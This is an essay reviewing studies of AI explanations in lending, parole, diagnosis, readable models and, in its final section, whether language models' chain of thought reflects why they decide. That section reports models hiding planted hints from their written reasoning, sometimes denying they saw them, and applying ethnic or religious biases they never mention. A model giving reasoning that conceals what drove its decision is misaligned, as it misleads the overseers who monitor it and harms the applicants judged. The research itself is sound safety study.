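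The last row of the table is the most important for a lender deciding whether to introduce explanations. People given both explanations and the fullest disclosure made decisions about as fair as people given neither. The disclosure mostly offset the harm from the explanations. This is good evidence that a lender already showing explanations to its staff should also tell them about known biases and proxies, but it doesn't support introducing both to make decisions fairer.

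Disclosure also didn't persuade everyone. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others forgot which colleges were for women. A lender that knows its model's approval rates and proxies could correct the model instead. Goyal and colleagues note that this isn't always possible, for instance when a company can use a model only through a vendor's interface.

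### Parole decisions and the problem of small numbers

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about warnings in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people in the US, half of them Black and half White, to grant or deny parole to candidates based on criminal records, personal details and photographs. Each participant decided alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias, in an order that varied between participants. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each input contributed to it.

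The researchers measured the gap between the percentages of Black and White candidates each participant denied parole. It averaged 27 points when people worked alone, 19 with recommendations and 14 with the bias chart added. The gap between men and women also narrowed, from 23 points to 19 and then 12. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

The recommendations and charts were artificial. The AI recommended granting and denying parole equally often within every group, regardless of who had reoffended, so its advice was right exactly half the time. The researchers generated the bias charts from random numbers, so a participant who took a chart seriously was responding to a bias that didn't exist.

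A more serious problem with the experiment is that participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and a gap between two groups tends to shrink as the number of decisions grows. Changing one decision moves the gap by 25 points when there are four Black and four White candidates, but by only about 6 points when there are 16 of each.

People who decided every case by tossing a fair coin would have no racial bias, but the racial gaps in their decisions would still average 27 points after 8 decisions, 20 after 16 and 14 after 32. These figures almost exactly match the reported gaps. Daish and colleagues report that they simulated the design beforehand and found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. Even so, the close match makes it hard to credit the charts with the improvement. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions in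 each condition would settle whether the charts caused it.

Other results from the experiment don't depend on small gaps. People agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the bias charts and 57% of the time with them, which was not a significant difference. The charts made the system harder to use, reducing its usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. The loan experiment is better evidence about what a warning can do because it had more participants, equal numbers of decisions and charts from a working model.

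### Doctors with a faulty model

In medicine, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case histories and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary model for some cases and from a deliberately biased one for others. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

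Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how that changed.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model did much more harm than the ordinary one did good. The heat maps recovered at most a fifth of the loss, and that improvement wasn't statistically significant. The margin of error includes a benefit of up to 7 points, so heat maps may help somewhat, but they were far from an adequate safeguard against a model with a systematic fault.

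The result is more worrying because it came from clinicians working on a familiar problem rather than from people recruited online. It also fits the findings on accidental cues in X-rays, where explanations were much more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. The clinicians had no particular reason to suspect that a model would diagnose pneumonia based on a patient's age.

### Radiologists and a language model's reasoning

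A language model can explain a diagnosis in ordinary medical language, which doctors may find easier to check than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

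The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, 9.7 points higher than the group given the list, and 7.2 points higher than the group given the diagnosis alone. The 7.2-point advantage is the best estimate of what the reasoning added, but its confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists. When the researchers adjusted for differences in experience and computer skills, the advantage over the diagnosis alone was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

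Part of the advantage may also have come from better diagnoses. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers, and it got 80% of the cases right that way, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the radiologists were right 94% of the time with the reasoning and 90% with the diagnosis alone, which wasn't a significant difference. But that comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and the radiologists still did better with the reasoning in a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's errors.

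The researchers also recorded how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. The ranges in the table cover cases with correct explanations and cases with incorrect ones. For the list of five, the figures refer to the first diagnosis.

| Format | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
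| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists judge whether it was right. The figures support this when the comparison is with a list of five possible diagnoses, which led radiologists to accept most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. The researchers suggest that such a list can look complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses.

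Radiologists who saw the reasoning, however, accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the diagnosis with almost no explanation. They were more accurate mainly because they accepted more of the correct diagnoses. They also followed a correct diagnosis about as often when the reasoning was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%). If they had been checking the reasoning closely, they would probably have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was wrong.

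GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the radiologist groups, so a format could have improved their results simply by leading them to follow GPT-4 more often. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, which would increase the benefit of following it but might make the remaining errors harder to catch.

### Two studies of melanoma

An explanation can also name the medical signs that support a diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles, names features that dermatologists already look for, and marks where they appear. A plain heat map doesn't show why an area matters, so doctors have to guess, and they may assume the model relied on whatever they see there.

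Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave these explanations. A later study from the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found that they weren't significantly more accurate. More trust without clearly better accuracy is a warning sign for a hospital, because doctors could come to rely on the system more without being able to tell when it is wrong.

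The later study did find a gain in accuracy. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each with the AI's predictions, then diagnosed the same images again with explanations added. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. That is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the two studies. The later system was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the earlier one showed them all. The dermatologists also had fewer tasks, because they no longer had to rate their confidence and trust in each case. If these reasons are right, showing people a few reliable explanations may help them even when showing many at once doesn't.

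The dermatologists always saw the explanations second, though, so some may have improved because they were looking at the images again. The researchers reply that doctors remember medical images poorly, but the studies they cite concern radiology. Even a dermatologist who had forgotten an image could have improved with practice. A group that saw the unexplained predictions twice would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition.

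*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several studies, showing similar cases or naming medical concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and their measured performance. Feature attributions more often improved opinions, and their effect on decisions was less clear. These findings support the approach in the melanoma studies, although Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile. Haag found no significant difference between kinds of explanation, but most experiments in that meta-analysis used post-hoc methods, so it offers little evidence about systems that learn medical concepts directly.

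### Why explained advice persuades

Explanations don't help people catch more faults, partly because they also give people reasons to accept the recommendation. A chart with five red bars and two blue ones gives a loan officer five apparent reasons to refuse. In the loan experiment, some participants just counted the bars. One had learned that the model was biased but still agreed that a woman would pay late, because she had more negatives than positives. Without the bar for gender, the positives would have outweighed the negatives.

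Explanations from language models can be persuasive in the same way. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions and a language model's answers. When the answers came with explanations, people relied more on both correct and incorrect ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

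Contradictions can help ordinary readers notice a model's mistakes, but a company can't count on its model to contradict itself whenever it is wrong. Sources are more practical because the company can require them for every answer. If a model cites the relevant clause when an employee asks about a supplier's contract, the employee can check the answer against it instead of relying on a fluent summary.

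Checking an AI's answer also takes effort, and people may reasonably decide it isn't worthwhile. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much people could earn for a correct answer. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze from scratch.

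Dermatologists' eye movements suggest that explanations can add to their work. In the second melanoma study, they looked at an average of 14 points on the screen when they agreed with an unexplained AI prediction and 20 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages rose to 17 and 23. When the AI was wrong, there was no significant difference in eye movements between explained and unexplained predictions, so there is no sign that the explanations drew special attention to its mistakes.

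A loan officer with 60 files to finish that day has much less time for each decision than a volunteer in an experiment. If reading the chart takes a minute and rarely changes the decision, the officer will probably stop reading it, though the bank could still record that a person had reviewed every refusal.

### When people can check the answer

Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people make better decisions only if they help people verify that the AI's answer is correct. This would explain much of the mixed evidence. If an AI draws a path through a maze, a person can follow it to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A loan officer can see from a chart that the model counted an applicant's time in her job against her, but can't use the chart to check whether she would repay the loan, because that isn't known yet.

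A chart can still help the officer judge whether a reason is acceptable. The officer can see that the model shouldn't use an applicant's gender without knowing whether she would repay. But the loan experiment shows that recognising an unacceptable reason isn't enough. The officer also has to work out what the model would have recommended without it, which participants found difficult, and then be willing to overrule the model.

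The results don't show that expertise is enough for people to use explanations well, although it should make answers easier to check, since a radiologist can compare a diagnosis with the scan. Jabbour's clinicians still followed the biased models, and in the second melanoma study, how much the explanations helped dermatologists was unrelated to their years of experience. The first melanoma study found that more experienced dermatologists benefited more, but it measured experience by how often they examined skin with a magnifying instrument. Regular practice at the specific task may therefore matter more than years in the profession.

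Companies can also change when people see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before they accepted a recommendation. One asked them to make their own decision first, another made them wait for the recommendation, and a third showed it only on request. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

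Asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's advice may make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research showing that diagnostic suggestions improve doctors' accuracy when they arrive before the doctor has formed a hypothesis, but do little afterwards. Delaying the advice could still prevent some over-reliance, so whether a hospital should do it depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors cause.

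Staff opinions aren't enough to decide whether to deploy explanations. Dermatologists trusted the first melanoma system more without becoming clearly more accurate, and radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful although their results differed by format. A company could instead test staff with and without explanations on past cases with known outcomes, including some where the AI's recommendation was wrong. It could count separately how often they reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice.

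## Models simple enough to read

A company can avoid the weaknesses of after-the-fact explanations by using a model that doesn't need them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should do this wherever a wrong decision could seriously harm someone, as in medicine and criminal justice.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, treats an explanation as a second model that approximates an opaque one. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an approximation that matched the original in every case would make the original unnecessary. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and its user can't tell which those are. An explanation can also match the predictions but get the reasons wrong. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both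 of which correlate with race. A second model could reproduce most of those predictions using race, which would wrongly suggest that the original relied on race.

This is a strong argument against approximations such as LIME's linear models. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which can be exactly true of a model even though they leave out most of it. Rudin objects that counterfactuals are often not enough for a serious decision, partly because the smallest change that would reverse the result differs from person to person.

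The argument also depends on readable models being about as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or number of arrests). Any dataset is finite, so many different models will fit it about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

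Rudin suspects that large sets of similarly accurate models are common, because very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data. A large set probably contains a simple model, but it could consist entirely of complicated ones, so someone has to look for a simple one on each dataset.

### Adding up points

One of Rudin's examples is a score for the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It has only five lines. They include one point for two or more prior arrests, one for an arrest under a local ordinance, one for being aged 18 to 24 at release, and minus one for being 40 or older. The total gives the risk:

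| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 1 + 1 = 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 1 − 1 = 0, which corresponds to a risk of 26.9%. A judge can add up the score by hand and see what it leaves out, such as how serious the latest crime was.

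People have written such scores by hand since the 1920s, but a program called RiskSLIM found this one from data. It looks for the table that minimises:

average error + λ × number of lines

Each line's points must be a whole number from −10 to 10, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a shorter table. Even ten candidate inputs allow 21¹⁰ possible tables (about 17 trillion), so the program has to rule out most of them without trying them.

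Another program, CORELS, produces short lists of rules. One list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, it had similar error rates to COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and if a clerk had a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 entries, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake.

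The comparison is better evidence against keeping models secret than against making them complex. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if its owner published it. Three rules can match COMPAS, but that doesn't show they can match a modern neural network.

### Adding up curves

A points table is crude. The score above treats a 25-year-old and a 39-year-old identically. A generalised additive model replaces the points for each input with a curve, then adds up the heights of the curves:

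score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ might be age, and f₁ might be the curve that converts age into an amount of risk. The last step turns the score into a probability using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The average risk was about 10%, which corresponds to a baseline score of −2.2. Being 86 adds about 0.35 to the score, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If a patient has both and nothing else changes the score, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% risk of death.

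Their training method builds the curves from many small decision trees. It then searches the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that matter in combination, such as age and cancer, and adds a few of these as heat maps. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a popular version of this design.

The pneumonia model has 56 curves and heat maps, which a doctor with some patience could read in an afternoon. A second model by the same team, for predicting hospital readmissions, has 4,456. That is too many for anyone to read, so the researchers showed only the six that raised each patient's risk most. The six numbers are exactly what the model added to the patient's risk score, but like any short explanation, the list leaves out the rest of the calculation.

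Like rankings of inputs, the curves can differ noticeably between equally accurate models, according to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025). A curve therefore doesn't necessarily show how the disease itself behaves.

### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues chose pneumonia because of a large US project in the 1990s to predict patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

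*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes a less accurate system that learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

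The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have corrected the networks for asthma, but it had no way of knowing what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have done well because of prompt treatment. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead, because the team could fix the problem there by changing one number.

Two decades later, the additive model learned the asthma pattern again from the records of 14,199 patients. Its curves also showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed these patterns, which may have the same cause. An expert can delete or redraw such a curve, but neither change fully fixes the problem. Deleting the asthma curve treats asthma as harmless, and redrawing it requires a number that can't be estimated from the records. Related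 inputs such as wheezing may also still carry part of the pattern.

This example is the best argument for readability because an ordinary outcome test would have missed the fault. Asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them low-risk would have scored well. Finding the fault still depended on doctors who already knew that asthma is dangerous and who were reviewing a general rule before anyone used it on patients.

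### The cost in accuracy

On the pneumonia data, the readable additive model predicted at least as well as an opaque one. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Rudin gives a similar example from lending, a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. She reports that readable models did just as well on the data, and her team's additive model won a prize.

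Larger comparisons have mixed results. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 real datasets and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times for every loss. After tuning, EBM scored 1292 and LightGBM, a popular method that combines hundreds of decision trees, scored 1532, so LightGBM should beat EBM about 80% of the time.

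However, Elo ratings are based on wins and don't account for their margins. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared average AUC on 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. EBM averaged 0.919 and LightGBM 0.917. Krishnamoorthy's method came within 1.4 points of the tree-based models while using 14 to 28 times fewer components. Much of the performance lost in making a model readable may therefore come from keeping it short rather than from building it as a sum of separate curves.

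Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. The strongest models for tables are now large neural networks that their developers train in advance and that adapt to a new table without the usual retraining. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the company's model scored 1866 on TabArena and LightGBM scored 1404, which implies that the company's model would beat LightGBM about 93% of the time. Prior Labs didn't include EBM, but EBM usually loses to LightGBM, so it is unlikely to match Prior Labs' model.

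Even so, the gap can nearly disappear on a particular problem. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.8430 for EBM and 0.8440 for TabICL, an earlier model of the same general type as Prior Labs'. EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

Rudin's claim is right about many datasets but too strong as a general rule. A company can't tell in advance whether the claim holds for its own data, or which readable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at yes-or-no questions such as whether a borrower will repay.

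Rudin proposes that regulators ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of the readable alternatives. The weaker proposal suits this evidence better, because a lender and its regulator could see how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds on the lender's own applicants.

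### What readers still miss

A readable model satisfies the first premise of the argument for explanation, because the rule people read is the one that produced the output. People may still use that rule poorly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some could see the model's workings, and the model displayed either a few inputs or many.

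People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at catching its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted them from apartments that were obviously unusual. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule had an easier job because they had one strange rule to consider and no individual case to decide. A readable model therefore probably helps people who review it before deployment more than staff who glance at it during each decision.

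Some faults can't be found by reading the rule. The CORELS list openly treats young men differently from young women, but it never mentions race, so a reader can't see how it affects Black and White defendants. Rudin notes that age and criminal history correlated with race in all her team's datasets. As with the lender's rule about employment records, the only way to find out is to count the results for each group. Rudin argues that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model, and an auditor can at least see from a short list of inputs which proxies to check.

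### Images, text and named concepts

All of this works only when each input means something on its own. A curve for age makes sense, but a curve for the brightness of one pixel doesn't, because that pixel may show lung in one X-ray and background in the next. Text has the same problem, since the effect of a word depends on the words around it. A general-purpose language model accepts any text and can carry out almost any task, so there is no fixed list of inputs to draw curves for. A company that uses one to summarise contracts or run software agents can't use a points table instead.

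Researchers have tried to extend the approach by making a network describe an image in terms people understand before classifying it. In a concept bottleneck model for birds, one part of the network scores named concepts, such as "yellow legs" or "blue wings", and a simple linear model then identifies the bird from those scores. People used to choose the concepts in advance, and often chose ones that were useless for the task or that the network couldn't detect.

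De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, took the concepts from a trained network instead. They used a second network to separate its activations into distinct patterns, and showed GPT-4.1 images that did and didn't trigger each one so that it could give the pattern a name. GPT-4.1 then labelled about 1,000 images per concept, and the researchers trained the new model on those labels. They limited it to about five concepts per decision. It beat earlier concept models but not the original networks:

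| Task | Original network | Five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% |
| Everyday images | 76.2% | 72.2% |

A loss of almost seven points on skin lesions is a serious drawback in a clinic, and De Santis told MIT News that the trade-off still needs work. But a doctor can correct the concepts behind a diagnosis. The model wrongly diagnosed one lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero produced the right answer.

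The names can mislead, though, because small variations in a concept's score can carry information unrelated to its name, a problem known as leakage. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in an earlier method with random words, the method still matched the original network's accuracy on birds, using only one or two words per decision. Limiting their own model to a few concepts reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it.

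Conversely, a task may depend on something nobody has named. *Concept frustration* (2026) points out that a concept model can then lose accuracy. Also, only the last step of these models is readable. The doctor can see that blue-gray nests decided the diagnosis, but not how the network detected them.

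## Whether a language model's written reasoning shows why it decided

A company can't turn a general-purpose language model into a points table, but it can often read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Unlike LIME's explanations, this text comes from the model itself rather than from a second model that approximates it. It still may not reflect the computation that produced the decision.

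### Reasoning before and after the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. If the lender's model writes "refuse" and then gives a reason, that reason is a rationale composed to fit the decision and can't have affected it. If the model writes its reasoning first, that reasoning can affect the decision, and the model may be unable to solve hard problems without it.

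Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model sometimes has to write down its reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and can return to the bottom only if the model writes it down and reads it again, so the chain of thought serves as working memory. To decide whether an applicant can afford a loan, a model might add up a dozen debts, convert the total into a monthly payment and compare that with her income. If it can't do all of this in one pass through the layers, it has to write down intermediate results.

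So some of the reasoning must be in the text, but not necessarily all of it. The model can draw on the whole application whenever it writes a token. The applicant's religion could lead it to describe her debts as "a serious concern" rather than "manageable", and the next sentences would follow from that description. The arithmetic would be correct, and the model would have used it, but the text would not show that her religion had changed the decision.

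Training also shapes the written reasoning. Developers train language models to give answers that people approve of. When a user asks an ordinary model to think step by step, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the output. Reasoning models, by contrast, are trained to reason at length, and developers mostly reward only the final answer, so their chains of thought can contain things that a polished answer would not, such as a plan to cheat. But this training rewards text that leads to good answers, and a model can reach a good answer without listing everything that influenced it.

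### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can check whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer by adding a known cause to the prompt. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions from 13 sets of reasoning problems. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer, and in others, the researchers reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, because the models switched to the answer the cue favored and wrote reasoning to support it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

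Neither of those models was a reasoning model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer in the question's metadata. When a model changed its answer to the one the hint pointed to, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and R1's in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in a question while demonstrably using one.

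*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to try option C first, and the model might then work through C and accept it. The text could correctly report the steps that produced the answer but leave out why the model started with C. This defence works for a maths problem, where the steps can be checked. It is much less useful to an auditor looking for discrimination, who needs to find the cause that was left out.

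### Biases missing from the reasoning

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that affect models' decisions but go unmentioned in their reasoning. The decisions were more realistic than those in tests that put the answer in a file's metadata. Seven models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3) assessed 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They reasoned about each one before making a yes-or-no decision.

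The search for biases is automated. For each task, a language model reads 30 applications without seeing any decisions and proposes factors that might sway a biased judge. Another model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third checks whether the reasoning cites the factor as a justification. Calling the applicant's religion irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating it doesn't.

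A factor must meet two conditions to count as an unverbalised bias. The first is that it changes decisions in one direction more than chance would explain. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the factor, and c the number in which it approves only the other version. If the factor has no effect, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

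χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A larger result is harder to attribute to chance. Because the researchers tested dozens of factors on each model, they required much stronger evidence for each factor than a single test would need. The second condition is that the model cites the factor in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

One of the loan results concerns religion. Over 2,500 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. That is a net difference of about 92 approvals. The odds of so large an imbalance arising by chance were about one in a million, which implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 221 in favour of the minority religion and 129 against it:

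(221 − 129)² / (221 + 129) ≈ 24

The model cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped decisions, or about 43 of the 350. In one flipped pair, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version but decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other.

The 12.4% is easy to misread because the models' answers vary randomly from run to run, so some decisions would have flipped anyway. If chance accounts for the 129 flips against the minority religion and a similar number in its favour, religion changed only about 92 decisions. A model that cited religion in all 92 would have cited it in 26% of all flips, and the bias would still have counted as unverbalised under the 30% threshold. But Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in at most 43 cases, so on that estimate it left religion out of at least half the decisions that religion changed.

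The result for ethnicity is much clearer. Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often over 1,490 pairs, which implies that the decision flipped in about 150 pairs, roughly 120 in favor of the minority applicant and 30 against. The model cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the flipped pairs, or two or three cases. The table gives the flipped-decision figures for these and other biases.

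| Model and task | What raised approvals | Rise in approvals | Cited in flipped decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal rather than casual writing | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Being female | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Speaking Spanish | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
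| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan. A reader would discover the problem only by comparing the two chains of thought.

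In the six models other than Grok, every gender bias the researchers detected favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured a minority. The researchers suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but have no direct evidence for this. A US lender couldn't dismiss these biases as help for disadvantaged groups, because deciding by religion or ethnicity is disparate treatment whichever group benefits.

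### How often models cite what moved them

Models often cite the factors the researchers suspected of influencing them. For the six models other than Grok, Arcuschin and colleagues set aside 81% of factor-model pairs because the model cited the factor too often, and 17% because they found no significant effect. Only 2.5% were unverbalised biases, where the factor had a significant effect but the model seldom cited it.

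That doesn't mean models disclose 81% of their biases. Models had already cited more than half of the factors set aside for being cited when reasoning about the original applications, and the researchers never tested whether those factors changed any decisions. A model could also omit a factor from its reasoning in 60% of flipped decisions, and the researchers would still set that factor aside as cited.

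A factor that affects a model's decisions can appear in its written reasoning for one task but not for another. When the researchers tested English proficiency in hiring, it raised acceptances by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. In loan decisions, Gemma 3 12B hardly ever cited it, as the table shows. Employers often have a legitimate interest in an applicant's English, which may be why a model mentions it in hiring decisions.

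How often responses mention demographic factors also varies between models. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok's reasoning described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts this as citing the factor, so it would miss a bias when the reasoning mentions the factor but wrongly dismisses it.

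The researchers compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without that training. In loan decisions, both models had the same number of biases that their written reasoning didn't mention.

The researchers also checked their method on known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either openly or without mentioning it. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. However, the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended factor. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed factors for this reason, but some flawed ones may remain.

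The method can only find biases that a language model proposes, but it is still better than relying on a list that people write themselves. It found the preferences for formal writing and flawless English, which an audit limited to race and gender would have missed. A company could test the model it intends to use this way, since the method needs only that model's inputs and outputs.

It would need to, because these results don't give rates for current models. Vohra and Ravikiran's name tests on newer models can't supply those rates, because most of them ran with reasoning turned off.

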